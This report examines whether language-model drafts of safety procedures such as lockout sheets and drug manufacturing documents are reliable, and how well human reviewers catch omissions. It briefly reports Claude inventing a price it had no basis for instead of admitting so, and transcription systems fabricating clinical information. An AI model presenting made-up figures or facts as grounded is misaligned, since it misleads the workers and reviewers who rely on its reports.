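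- **Overspecification.** Asked for a measure of how well the vehicle protects troops, the experts chose a 95% chance of detecting a mine. Claude wanted the vehicle to protect people, infrastructure and information from threats that included terrorism and disease, which nobody could test.

All the passages used the right jargon and layout, including the fiscal year for dollar amounts. In one of them, Claude also left out the gunship that Bulldog has to communicate with, although the description it received mentioned the aircraft.

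The models might have done better if the description had given them a basis for a price. Topcu and colleagues reasonably reply that Claude should have admitted it had none instead of inventing a price. The people who read the passages also knew that a model had written them, the experts' text came from a single case, and all three models are long out of date. Current models would probably give more sensible prices, but resemblance to a good document is still a weak basis for judging one, however capable the model.

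### Comparisons closer to a working procedure

No published blinded comparison appears to cover lockout sheets or other industrial SOPs. The nearest study of real instructions used the Injectable Medicines Guide, which nurses in Britain's National Health Service follow to prepare and give drugs by injection or drip. In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, Jones (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite 20 of the Guide's drug entries to make them clearer without changing the content. Three intensive care pharmacists then compared the new text with the old.

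At least one pharmacist found an omission in 30 of the 153 subsections (20%), an addition in 7 and a changed meaning in 18. In one place, "hypotension" (low blood pressure) had become "hypertension" (high blood pressure). Some omissions were partly the researchers' fault, because they had misread an earlier recommendation and told GPT-4 to remove the size of the infusion bags. Half of the pharmacists' comments on omissions in the dilution instructions concerned bag volume.

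Human editors had revised the same 20 guides between 2019 and 2024, and their revisions scored about the same as GPT-4's on a standard readability formula. But the pharmacists didn't check the human revisions for lost content, so nobody knows whether 20% is worse than what people do. Jones also compared GPT-4's versions of two other guides with versions that researchers had improved through repeated user testing. The user-tested versions were easier to read, and in an earlier simulation study user-tested guides had led to 2.5 times as many error-free doses.

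Nelson and Wright (2026), in *Beyond GPT-4*, object that GPT-4 dates from March 2023 and that the test was unusually hard because professionals had already edited these guides carefully. They expect models to help more with documents that hospitals write locally and in a hurry. Jones notes that most medication errors related to guidelines involve such local documents. Nelson and Wright's expectation is reasonable but still needs to be tested, and a hurried document is also more likely to lack the facts that a model would need to improve it.

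In a study by Caliskan and colleagues in Istanbul, a newer model, GPT-5, wrote better surgical checklists than people did. *GPT-5 Made Better Surgery Checklists Than Humans* (2026) summarises the study, which appeared in *World Journal of Surgery*. Three raters scored 12 checklists by GPT-5 and 12 by people without knowing who had written them. The checklists covered care before and after stomach and bowel operations. GPT-5's included 97% of the items in the published guidelines, compared with 89% for the human ones, and the raters also found GPT-5's clearer.

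However, GPT-5's checklists were longer, and the researchers worried that staff would skip items. THERP's figures suggest that the extra length would cause few additional skips. Suppose it raises the chance of skipping any one item from 0.003 to 0.01, the largest increase between THERP's short and long procedures. Staff would then carry out 0.97 × 0.99, or 96%, of the guideline items with GPT-5's list and 0.89 × 0.997, or 89%, with the human one. This calculation doesn't apply if staff find the long list so tedious that they stop using it.

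A more serious limitation is that the raters measured coverage against published guidelines. GPT-5 was weaker at adapting the lists to particular patients, such as someone who has had months of chemotherapy.

Other blinded comparisons used documents that nobody follows step by step. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), 21 raters preferred a GPT model's plans for storing and sharing research data to human-written plans supplied by the US National Institutes of Health. They rated plans by Meta's Llama about the same as the human ones. Incompleteness was among the most common complaints about all three sets of plans. In *Comparative Analysis of Six Large Language Models' Generative Ability*, however, a human-written technical text about eye medicine beat those of all six models on accuracy and thoroughness.

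### What a fair comparison needs

A plant could answer this question for its own procedures by running a small trial in which people and a model each draft sheets for the same 20 or 30 machines. Whether the result meant anything would depend on several details of the trial.

The human writer and the model need the same information about the site. If the writer visits the press and the model receives only its name, the trial mostly measures the value of the visit. The plant could give the model the writer's notes and photographs. It could also repeat the trial, giving the model only what a busy supervisor would type, because many drafts will be written that way.

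Both sides also need **the same review**. A published human procedure has usually been edited and corrected, so comparing it with a model's raw output is unfair to the model. It is also unfair to compare a technician's unaided first draft with a model's draft that three engineers have corrected. Reviewers shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote each draft. *Human Evaluation of Procedural Knowledge Graph Extraction from Text* (2024), in which people rated lists of steps that a model or a human expert had extracted from documents, found that raters tended to be slightly more forgiving towards people. Hiding the source is practical, as only 3 of the 21 raters of data management plans recognised the GPT model's work as a machine's.

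**A comparison should weight faults by severity.** Suppose a technician's sheet lacks four minor details, such as where to return the keys, and the model's sheet lacks only the release step. A simple count favours the model. If the plant gives a minor fault 1 point and a potentially fatal one 100, the technician's sheet scores 4 and the model's 100. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the plant should set them before anybody sees the drafts.

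**Time comparisons have to include checking.** If a technician takes eight hours to write a sheet and two to check it, and a model's draft takes ten minutes plus six hours of checking against the machine, the saving is about four hours, or 38%. Counting only drafting time would give 98%. The practitioner in The Safety Mag says the client's team spent the days it saved on consulting workers and assessing risks. A plant that did the same could end up with better procedures even if the model's first drafts were somewhat worse than its own.

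### Worse than what?

An expert's draft is the hardest for a model to beat. *The Art of Writing and Implementing Standard Operating Procedures (SOPs) for Laboratories* recommends that somebody who knows the procedure write it, ideally one of the staff who will follow it, and that users try it out before it is final. Practice may well fall short, because only one of the quality-management guidelines the review covers mentions anything like a tryout.

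Many writers start from an existing procedure. *Ten simple rules on how to write a standard operating procedure* advises researchers to look for existing templates and to ask other groups for their SOPs. This saves work, but a procedure written for one press may not suit another. A small workshop may have nothing to copy and rely on the fitter's memory.

The earlier estimates for the press can show how much the choice of baseline matters. If the sheet lists the release step, a fitter skips it on 0.003 of jobs. If the step isn't written down and four fitters in five know about it, nobody does it on 0.24 of jobs. The chances that each kind of sheet lacks the step, after review, are assumptions:

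| What the fitter works from | Chance that the step is missing | Unsafe jobs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's sheet, written at the press | 1% | 5 |
| Model's draft | 5% | 15 |
| Sheet copied from another press | 20% | 50 |
| No sheet | – | 240 |

On these assumptions, the same model's draft is three times as dangerous as the expert's sheet, less than a third as dangerous as the copy, and a sixteenth as dangerous as having no sheet. SPAR-H also ranks an incomplete procedure as better than none. The draft could easily become more dangerous than the copy if the safety officer tells the model little about the machine.

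Even the comparison with no sheet depends on how people react to a faulty one. A fitter without a sheet knows that something is missing and may ask a colleague, but a fitter with a sheet that looks complete has no reason to ask. If the faulty sheet is so convincing that only one fitter in five still thinks of the pressure, the unsafe share rises to 0.81. The model's draft then leads to about 43 unsafe jobs per 1,000, still far fewer than the 240 with no sheet. It becomes worse than no sheet only if more than about 29% of such drafts lack the step. Models' failure rates on everyday instructions and medical advice range from below to above 29%, although most of those failures are less dangerous than a missing release step.

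The 5% in the table also applies only if somebody who knows presses reviews the draft. A workshop that has never had a lockout sheet has the most to gain from a model's draft but is the least likely to employ such a person. A large plant with good reviewers probably has decent sheets already, so it would mainly save time. A sensible compromise for the workshop might be to pay an experienced press fitter to check the model's draft at the machine, which should take much less time than writing a sheet from scratch.

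## Do human reviewers notice a missing step?

The earlier estimate of unsafe jobs assumed that reviewers catch 60% of missing safety-critical steps, which now looks too high. In the closest experiments, which used messages to patients, software specifications and everyday instructions, people looking for faults usually found well under half of them. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on lockout sheets.

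An engineer could review the faulty press sheet carefully and still approve it. The engineer compares the shutdown sequence with the press manual, traces the disconnect switch to the pump motor, and finds every line correct. This review would have caught a wrong switch, but nothing on the sheet prompts the engineer to ask about trapped oil. To notice that the release step is missing, the engineer has to rely on something else, such as memory, the hydraulic diagram, OSHA's six elements or the press itself.

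It also takes more reading to establish that something is missing. A reviewer can see from one line that a torque value is wrong, but a step that seems to be missing may appear three pages later. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, when a physician on their team reviewed ten alleged omissions from AI-written consultation notes. For eight of them, the physician saw only part of the note, and declined to judge two of those eight, commenting on one that it would take more of the note to judge. Repetition makes the search longer, and 32% of 1,791 facts that Fox and colleagues located in consultation notes appeared in more than one place.

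### Learning from something that isn't there

Psychologists have studied a similar difficulty, called the feature-positive effect, since Jenkins and Sainsbury noticed it in pigeons in 1969. People and animals find it easier to connect an outcome with something present than with something absent. Rassin, in *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect*, describes the best-known demonstration in people, by Newman and colleagues in 1980. Participants looked at cards with four symbols each, guessed whether each card was "good", and then learned whether they were right. They needed 17.8 cards on average to work out the rule when a triangle made a card good, and 62.9 when the absence of the triangle did.

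The effect is weaker when the same people do both kinds of task. In a 1982 experiment by Richardson and Massel, participants needed 39 attempts for a present symbol and 59 for an absent one. Rassin gave 82 students ten puzzles. In each, they had to work out which symbol's presence or absence predicted a picture of a cat. On average, they solved 2.93 of the five presence puzzles and 2.52 of the five absence puzzles. The difference is small, about 0.27 standard deviations, and one student in five did better on the absence puzzles.

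A company probably couldn't use such a test to pick reviewers who are good at noticing gaps. When Rassin gave it to 66 students twice, five weeks apart, the correlation between their two scores was only 0.34.

An absent symbol may be harder to identify than a present one because people have to recall what they saw before, rather than just recognise what is in front of them, and the number of things that might be absent has no limit. Rassin notes that nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the reviewer's task well. Newman's participants at least saw the triangle on other cards and learned after every guess whether they were right. A novice reviewing the press sheet gets no such feedback and may never have seen a release step on any sheet. An engineer who has bled a hundred presses is much better placed to notice the omission, because thinking of the lock brings the release step to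 mind.

### Accepting a machine's draft

A reviewer of a model's draft may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

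Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. Correct suggestions presumably helped, which would explain part of the difference, and the radiologists were looking at wrong answers rather than missing ones. Still, a reviewer who has approved ten good drafts from a model is in much the same position as the radiologists were after their first ten mammograms.

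Fluent prose may strengthen the bias by making a draft sound more certain than it should. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as a plausible concern that none of the studies it covers tested directly. The choice of reviewer may also matter. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a literature review for nuclear plants, cites a meta-analysis in which people with more experience of AI systems were more likely to trust them. A plant that asks its most enthusiastic ChatGPT user to review the drafts could be choosing the person most likely to accept them.

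Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to reviewing a model's draft. They planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review them. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors.

This result counts against the claim that people find omissions harder to notice than false statements. A likely explanation is that the physicians mostly read the drafts without looking things up. Without checking, a reader can't tell a plausible wrong dose from a right one, and nothing in the draft shows that a warning is missing. Omissions should become harder to notice than false statements once reviewers check each line against a manual, since that exposes wrong values but not missing steps. If so, a plant that responds to a bad draft by requiring more careful line-by-line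 checking will mostly find more wrong values. Biro and colleagues did not set out to test this explanation, and messages to patients are much shorter than most procedures.

Physicians do notice omissions when they know what a document should contain. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI-written summaries of patients' charts. Where they found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information. The comments don't show how many gaps the physicians overlooked. Fox and colleagues also cite three audits of notes written by AI scribes, in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors people found.

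### What careful readers find in two hours

Software engineers have measured document review more thoroughly than most professions have. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, studied how well 48 graduate students found faults in requirements documents, which set out what a program must do. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers from Lucent Technologies in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*.

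The readers worked in teams of three. Each reader spent up to two hours alone with a document, and the team then met to compile a joint list of faults. One was a 24-page description of a system for monitoring the water level in a steam generator, and the other was a 31-page description of a car's cruise control. The researchers knew of 42 faults in the first document and 26 in the second, all of which had arisen naturally.

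Some teams received only a list of fault types, which included several kinds of omission, and chose their own way of searching. Others received a checklist of general questions, such as whether the document defined all interfaces clearly. In the remaining teams, each member followed a different "scenario", a set of instructions for finding one class of fault. One member looked for inconsistent data types, one for incorrect functions, and one for missing or ambiguous functions. The teams found these shares of the known faults:

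| Readers and document | Own method | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |

Checklists didn't help either group, and the professionals did significantly worse with them than with their own methods. Across both documents, scenarios raised the professionals' average detection rate from 21% to 38%. That average comes from only six teams, and the rates count omissions together with other faults, so they don't show how many missing functions the readers found.

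The students did better than the professionals. They were taking a course in formal methods, and most of each document used a formal notation, so familiarity with the notation may have mattered more than years in the job. Similarly, a second-year apprentice might review the press sheet better than a senior manager who has never worked on a press.

If reviewers caught 21% of gaps instead of 60%, and the other assumed values stayed the same, the expected number of unsafe jobs would rise from 4 to 7.9. Using scenarios would lower it to 6.2. Scenarios would nearly double the detection rate but prevent only about a fifth of the unsafe jobs, because reviewers would still miss the gaps in most faulty sheets.

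### Do readers agree about what is wrong?

Chang and colleagues had to train people to find critical failures before they could test their model judge for How2Everything. In early pilots, which produced 300 annotations, many readers either marked every difference as critical or overlooked indisputable failures because the text read so smoothly. They were comparing short everyday procedures with versions from the web, which should be far easier than reviewing a lockout sheet.

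Chang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often readers disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Chance is the agreement expected between pairs drawn at random from all the verdicts.

In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians independently judged 250 possible omissions that a computer system had flagged in AI-written hospital summaries. Both accepted 71 as clinically meaningful, both rejected 109, and they disagreed about the other 70, so the observed disagreement is 70/250, or 0.28. Of their 500 verdicts, 212 (42.4%) were acceptances, so two verdicts drawn at random would differ with a probability of about 2 × 0.424 × 0.576 = 0.49. These figures give an alpha of 1 − 0.28/0.49, or about 0.43.

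The system had already shown these clinicians each possible gap, so their disagreement shows that experts can differ about whether something belongs in a document even when they know it is missing. Competent fitters would rarely disagree about including a step to release hydraulic pressure, but they might disagree about whether to mention gloves.

In the How2Everything pilots, alpha was only 0.273. Chang and colleagues then revised the training material, added examples of harmless and critical differences, and gave candidates a short qualification test. The three best candidates labelled 200 procedures, chosen because they needed no specialist knowledge, and alpha rose to 0.593. If readers called half of the procedures faulty, two readers would disagree on 20% of them instead of 36%.

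The experiment changed training and selection together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A plant could do both by showing its reviewers examples of real omissions and testing them before relying on their signatures. High agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are right, since all three might overlook the same gap.

The trained readers still agreed poorly about where a procedure first went wrong, with an alpha of 0.307. The location matters to whoever has to correct the document. A reviewer who writes "incomplete" on the press sheet has given a useful warning, but the author also needs to know that the missing step belongs between applying the lock and verifying isolation.

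### Changing how reviewers read

The easiest remedy is to warn reviewers, in a line on the review form, that something may be missing. In *Reducing the feature positive effect by alerting people to its existence* (2014), Rassin told participants that the answer to a problem might lie in an absence, and this reduced the effect. The warning could also encourage reviewers to report every trivial difference, as many of the early How2Everything readers did, so reviewers should have to state what harm each missing item could cause.

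Reviewers can also list the steps they expect before they open the draft, though this takes more effort. The reviewer stands at the press with the hydraulic diagram, writes down each form of energy and how to remove it, and then looks for each item in the draft. This gives the reviewer specific things to check instead of a vague search for anything missing. Reviewers' lists will have gaps too, but a reviewer who hasn't read the draft is less likely to leave out the same things.

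No experiment in the available evidence tests this remedy on people reviewing procedures. The support comes from psychological research on recall and from a study of model judges. Fox and colleagues found that the judges detected omissions better when they first listed the facts and then looked for each one. The remedy is also slow, and a company that adopted language models to save time may not want to spend an hour at the machine before anybody reads the draft.

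The list should come from the machine, because older documents are often incomplete too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and in one collection 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. Researchers had been using these notes as model answers. A reviewer who checks the press sheet against last year's approved sheet may also be relying on an incomplete document.

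Assigning each reviewer a hazard has better experimental support, because it resembles Porter and Votta's scenarios. For the press, one person could look only for hydraulic pressure, another for electrical supply, and a third for parts that might fall. Reviewers can easily give a quick yes to a general question such as "Does the procedure control all hazardous energy?", but they have to look at the press or its diagram to answer "Where can this press hold oil under pressure, and which step empties each place?"

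It isn't clear how much the detailed instructions in a scenario add. In *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, Lanubile and Calefato (2004) had 43 graduate students use either scenarios or focused checklists, both written from a particular perspective. They found no evidence that the scenarios' extra guidance made readers more effective or faster, and the students preferred the checklists. The benefit may therefore come mainly from giving each person a narrow task. If so, a plant could use one short checklist per hazard.

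Narrow tasks also leave some faults uncovered. Porter and Votta estimated that their scenarios covered only about half of the faults the general checklist covered. The scenario teams still did better, but if a plant assigns reviewers to hydraulic and electrical energy and not to gravity, nobody may check the raised ram. Starting from a standard list of energy types would reduce this risk, because the person assigning the work wouldn't need to know in advance that the press has an accumulator.

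### When a second signature adds little

Suppose that any one reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing the missing release step. Two reviewers who work independently both miss it with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the pair finds it 51% of the time. Suppose instead that the second reviewer sees the first signature and sometimes signs without reading. If that happens on a share *r* of occasions, and *m* is the chance that one reviewer misses the step, the chance that both miss it is

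m × (r + (1 − r) × m).

With *m* at 0.7, the results are:

| Second reviewer | Chance that somebody finds the gap |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Trusts the first four times in five | 34% |
| Trusts the first half the time | 40% |
| Always reads independently | 51% |

The first reviewer may also take less care, knowing that somebody else will check the sheet. If each reviewer's chance of finding the gap falls from 30% to 15%, two fully independent reviewers find it only 28% of the time, slightly less often than one careful reviewer, even though the second signature makes the sheet look safer.

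Even reviewers who never see each other's comments can miss the same omissions. Suppose a quarter of omissions are obvious, so that each reviewer finds 90% of them, and the rest are obscure, so that each finds 10%. One reviewer finds 30% of all omissions, but two together find only 39%. Two hydraulic engineers who trained at the same company might overlook the same missing step. Pairing an engineer with a fitter should help more, because each is likely to know of hazards that the other doesn't.

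Independence matters in meetings as well. The group review that HPOG recommends brings together different kinds of knowledge. In Porter and Votta's experiment, however, the professionals' meetings uncovered only 5.0% of the known faults for the first time, and left off the team's list 6.7% that individuals had already found. The difference was not significant, so the meetings brought no measurable gain. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may have talked readers out of a real fault, or that readers couldn't reconstruct what they had noticed.

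A plant can keep the benefit of a group discussion by collecting each person's written comments first. Somebody should then answer every comment, including those that only one person made. The fitter who asks about the accumulator may be the only person who has seen one fail, so deciding by majority could drop the most important comment.

Separate lists also give a rough estimate of how many gaps remain. If one reviewer finds six gaps and another finds five, with three in common, the estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. They have found eight between them, so about two may be left. If they had only one in common, the estimated total would be 30, and about 20 might be left. The estimate assumes that every gap is equally easy to find, so it is usually too low when some are obscure. It is useless if the second reviewer has read the first one's comments.

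Adding reviewers can't fully make up for weak reading. In *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992) gave nine independent teams the same document with a known number of planted faults. The results again confirmed that formal inspections of user requirements documents find a low share of the faults. Few plants could spare nine teams to review a lockout sheet, and reviewers who have never seen an accumulator won't add the missing step that empties it, however many of them there are.

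### More drafts than anybody can read

All these remedies take time, and a language model makes it easy to produce more drafts than reviewers can read properly. *One note in three* (2026), a study of three AI scribes, argues that doctors' sign-off is hard to sustain as a real check at the volume that scribes allow. In the final How2Everything round, three readers judged each of 200 procedures of at most 15 steps, at a total cost of $3,600, or $6 a judgement. At the average pay of $28 an hour, $6 covers up to 13 minutes.

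Suppose a safety officer has ten hours a week for review, enough to give five sheets two hours each, the limit for individual reading in Porter and Votta's experiment. If the plant starts drafting twenty sheets a week, each gets half an hour, which is barely enough to walk to the press and find its hydraulic diagram. Even with two hours for reading, most of the professional teams in the experiment found fewer than a third of the faults.

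No available study has tested a limit on the number of drafts. Yamani and colleagues' review provides some indirect support, mentioning an experiment in which higher risk made people more accurate but also made them spend longer verifying the machine's answers. They add that risk can instead make operators rely more on automation than on human colleagues. Telling an overloaded reviewer how dangerous the press is could therefore backfire unless the plant also gives them time to check.

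The plant could accept only as many drafts each week as its reviewers have time to check, and give more of that time to the more dangerous jobs. A sheet for a press with stored pressure might get two independent reviewers and a visit to the machine, while a card for sweeping the floor gets one quick reading. Somebody has to sort the drafts first, and should do it by looking at the equipment, because if the model's draft doesn't mention stored pressure, a manager who sorts by reading the drafts could easily give the press sheet only a quick reading.

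## What has gone wrong in practice, and who is answerable?

In the best-documented case so far, the company had hardly reviewed its documents. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter sent on 2 April 2026 to the owner of a company in Livonia, Michigan. Purolea made homeopathic drugs, including remedies for shingles and genital herpes. In a warning letter, FDA lists violations and gives the company 15 working days to reply. If the company doesn't correct them, FDA may seize its products or seek a court order against it.

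FDA investigators had inspected the factory over three days in October 2025. Purolea told them that it used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, to help it comply with FDA's rules. The agents had written drug specifications, procedures, and the master production records that set out how to make each batch. FDA cited the company for failing to make sure that these documents were accurate and met the manufacturing rules.

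The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed its drugs without process validation, which means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably makes products of the right quality. This is different from validating a written procedure. The company replied that it hadn't known of the requirement because, in FDA's wording, the AI agent "never told you it was required".

This omission is larger than the one on the press sheet because a whole stage of the work was missing. Purolea also seems to have assumed that nothing more was needed because the agent mentioned nothing more, which is a form of automation bias. It is harder to say how far the agent was at fault, because FDA doesn't report what the company had asked it and blacked out what is probably the product's name. A model has little reason to bring up process validation when asked for a mixing procedure, but it ought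 to do so when asked what the law requires before a drug goes on sale.

### How much of the case was about AI?

Most of the violations had no stated connection with AI. The investigators saw insects, filth, leaves and clutter in the factory, and a loading-bay door that opened from the production area to the outdoors. Purolea released its products without testing them for harmful microbes. It relied on suppliers' certificates for its ingredients without confirming that the suppliers' tests were reliable, even for ingredients at risk of contamination that has killed people elsewhere. FDA also classed the shingles and herpes remedies as unapproved new drugs. A company that ran its factory this way would probably have had trouble with procedures from any source.

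FDA reports no injury from Purolea's products and doesn't identify any step that the AI left out of a particular procedure. By the time of the letter, Purolea had stopped making drugs, but some of its unexpired products were still in distribution.

Kalie Richardson, a lawyer who commented on the case in Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), doesn't think FDA objects to drafting with AI. Richardson thinks the problem was that nobody reviewed the documents and that they were "completely inaccurate". The claim of inaccuracy goes further than FDA's letter, which gives no example of an inaccurate passage. Richardson's other point, that nobody at the company knew enough about the manufacturing rules to tell when the AI was wrong, has better support.

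If that is right, telling Purolea to review its documents would not have achieved much. A reviewer who had never heard of process validation could have read every page carefully without noticing that it was missing. The investigators noticed because they knew what the regulations require. A workshop with one press and no safety department is in a similar position, except that an OSHA inspector may never visit.

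According to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI*, the herpes products letter was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention artificial intelligence. Asa Waldstein, founder of the consultancy Apex Compliance, considers it the first to discuss the use of AI in quality systems in detail. Four letters can't show how common the problem is, because FDA inspects only some companies and investigators may not ask who or what wrote each document.

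### Safety documents that cite the wrong law

In September 2026 WorkSafeNB, the workplace safety regulator in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, warned employers about safety documents that AI tools had produced. Canadian HR Reporter's *WorkSafeNB warns employers* (2026) lists the faults that the regulator had seen:

- references to the laws of other Canadian provinces
- citations of US safety standards
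- inaccurate or incomplete content
- missing workplace hazards or required procedures
- privacy and confidentiality problems.

The first two items are direct evidence that models confuse jurisdictions, which was previously only a plausible guess. They also resemble ChatGPT's mistake in the University of Cambridge's test, where it assumed the setting was a school laboratory. The advisory doesn't establish how often such errors occur, since Canadian HR Reporter doesn't report how many documents were involved or how the regulator knew that AI had written them.

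People make some of these mistakes without AI. The regulator WorkSafeNB had already warned employers, in *Beware of misleading sales tactics* (May 2026), about firms that sell safety manuals and procedure templates as compliant with provincial law. It told employers to check the claim themselves. A template from Ontario could easily contain the same wrong references as a model's draft.

Wrong references are fairly easy to correct, because the name of the other province's law is on the page. The missing hazards are more dangerous and harder to notice. If a reviewer at a New Brunswick plant replaces every mention of OSHA on the press sheet with the correct provincial regulation, the sheet will look much more trustworthy, but the fitter will still not know about the oil in the accumulator.

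### What 514 workers reported

The widest evidence from workplaces is a survey by Tradesafe, a US company that sells lockout devices and other safety equipment. In September, Tradesafe questioned 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. Occupational Health & Safety's *Survey Finds Errors in AI-Generated Safety Procedures* (2026) gives the survey's publication date as 6 October. Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the survey.

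Of these, 399 had some view of how their workplace produces safety documents, and 51% of the 399 said their organisation used generative AI to help write these documents. This figure is closer to the subject than those from broader surveys of AI use, but the question covered hazard assessments and safety talks as well as procedures.

EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) reports that 36% of workers said they had personally seen a faulty AI-generated safety document. The question grouped outdated requirements, vague instructions, incorrect information and missing steps, so the figure does not show how many workers had seen a missing step. A worker who had once read a vague instruction to wear suitable gloves could truthfully have answered yes.

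One worker in five reported seeing an adverse outcome linked to such an error:

| Outcome | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| Near miss | 11% |
| Minor injury | 7% |
| Failed inspection | 6% |
| Damage to equipment or property | 5% |
| Serious injury | 3% |

These add up to 32%, so some workers must have reported more than one kind of outcome. If the 3% refers to the whole sample, it represents about 15 people. That is alarming if they are right, but so few reports could come from careless or mistaken answers. Several of these workers might also have seen the same accident. The workers judged for themselves that the document was to blame and that AI had written it, and someone on the shop floor may not be able to tell whether either was true.

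The survey can't show that model-written documents are worse than human-written ones, because the published results include no matching figure for faults in human-written documents. Many workers had presumably seen an outdated or vague procedure before ChatGPT existed. The 20% can't be used as an accident rate either, because nobody counted the documents in use or the jobs done from them.

Tradesafe also asked whether anybody independently reviewed the AI-generated documents before use. Overall, 49% said yes, but the answers varied a great deal with the respondent's role:

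| Role | Reported independent review |
|---|---|
| Company leaders | 74% |
| Supervisors and managers | 52% |
| Frontline workers | 36% |
| Safety professionals | 23% |

Herbert Post, a vice president of Tradesafe, suggests that leaders may believe in checks that workers never see. That is plausible, and it would matter because leaders decide how much time reviewers get. But the figure for safety professionals may also be low because a safety officer who asks a model for a draft and then corrects it may not count that as *independent* review, while the officer's director does. The number of safety professionals who took part also matters, and Human Resources Director doesn't give it. If there were only 40, 23% would be nine people.

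It is also unclear who answered. The 399 workers with a view of how documents are produced make up 78% of the sample, yet only 31% of frontline workers and 76% of leaders said they had one. If all three figures measure the same thing, fewer than a third of the respondents were frontline workers, even if everyone who was neither a frontline worker nor a leader had such a view. Otherwise, Tradesafe used different definitions for the figures. Either possibility is a reason not to treat the results as the experience of ordinary fitters.

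In a survey reported by EHS Today, 18% of workers said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety documents. EHS Today says the other 82% reported having no such policy, but that group may well include people who didn't know.

Tradesafe sells lockout devices and benefits from publicity about lockout, which is a reason for some caution. Its main recommendation is still sensible and doesn't require anyone to buy such devices. Post wants someone who knows the task and the site to review and sign each document before it reaches the shop floor.

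### Has a model-written procedure injured anybody?

A limited search found no published investigation that traces an injury to a procedure written by a language model. Canadian HR Reporter describes documented AI errors elsewhere in Canada, but these involve invented court cases and false details in patient records. In an Ontario audit, for example, nine of 20 transcription systems for doctors fabricated clinical information.

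This could mean that such injuries are rare, but it could also be too early to find them. In the earlier example of the faulty press sheet, a dangerous coincidence occurs on 1 job in 1,000, and the plant does 250 jobs a year. British firms in hazardous industries were drafting safety documents with AI by autumn 2024. If a plant had issued the sheet then and used it for two years, it would have done 500 jobs and had about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of no dangerous coincidence. After a serious accident, the investigation can also take years.

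On the same numbers, though, 39 in 100 plants with such a sheet would already have had at least one coincidence. Many of these would cause nothing worse than spilled oil, but if omissions this dangerous were common in issued procedures, some fitters would probably have been harmed by now. Either few model drafts with fatal gaps have got past the people who review and use them, or investigators haven't traced the resulting accidents to the drafts.

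The second possibility is quite likely. An accident report may record that a procedure lacked a step but not how the procedure was written. None of the US rules on drug manufacturing, process safety or lockout requires an employer to record that a model wrote the draft. The supervisor who pasted the text into the company's template two years ago may have left, and nobody will know what they asked the model.

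Companies could fix this easily by adding a line to the revision history that a controlled document usually has. The line could name the model, the date and the information the model was given. Regulators could also ask where a procedure came from. In Britain, HSE plans to consult in 2026/27 on changes to the country's injury reporting rules and on a digital reporting service. The service could include a box for the procedure's origin, though HSE hasn't proposed one.

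### Who has to answer for the document

On responsibility the rules agree. The company that issues a procedure answers for it, whoever or whatever wrote the draft.

Two regulations matter most for US drug makers. As The FDA Group's *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown* explains, 21 CFR 211.22(c) requires a company's quality unit, the group responsible for whether products meet the rules, to approve or reject every procedure that affects the quality of a drug. 21 CFR 211.100 requires manufacturers to have written production procedures, which the appropriate departments must draft, review and approve before the quality unit reviews and approves them. FDA also cited this section when it faulted Purolea for the missing process validation.

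FDA told Purolea that if it resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces. FDA treats outside contractors similarly, as extensions of the manufacturer. *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says companies are responsible for omissions in AI output as well as errors. *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), a summary by another law firm, DLA Piper, adds that FDA doesn't prohibit using AI for this work.

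American plants that handle large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals come under OSHA's process safety rule. Paragraph (f) of 29 CFR 1910.119 requires written operating procedures that cover each phase of operation, such as start-up, normal running and emergency shutdown. The procedures must also give operating limits and explain what happens if the plant goes outside them. These requirements help prevent some omissions, because a reviewer can check that there is a section on emergency shutdown, but they help less when a step is missing from that section. The employer must certify every year that the procedures are current and accurate.

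OSHA's lockout rule makes the employer responsible for the yearly inspection of each procedure, and the employer must certify that it took place.

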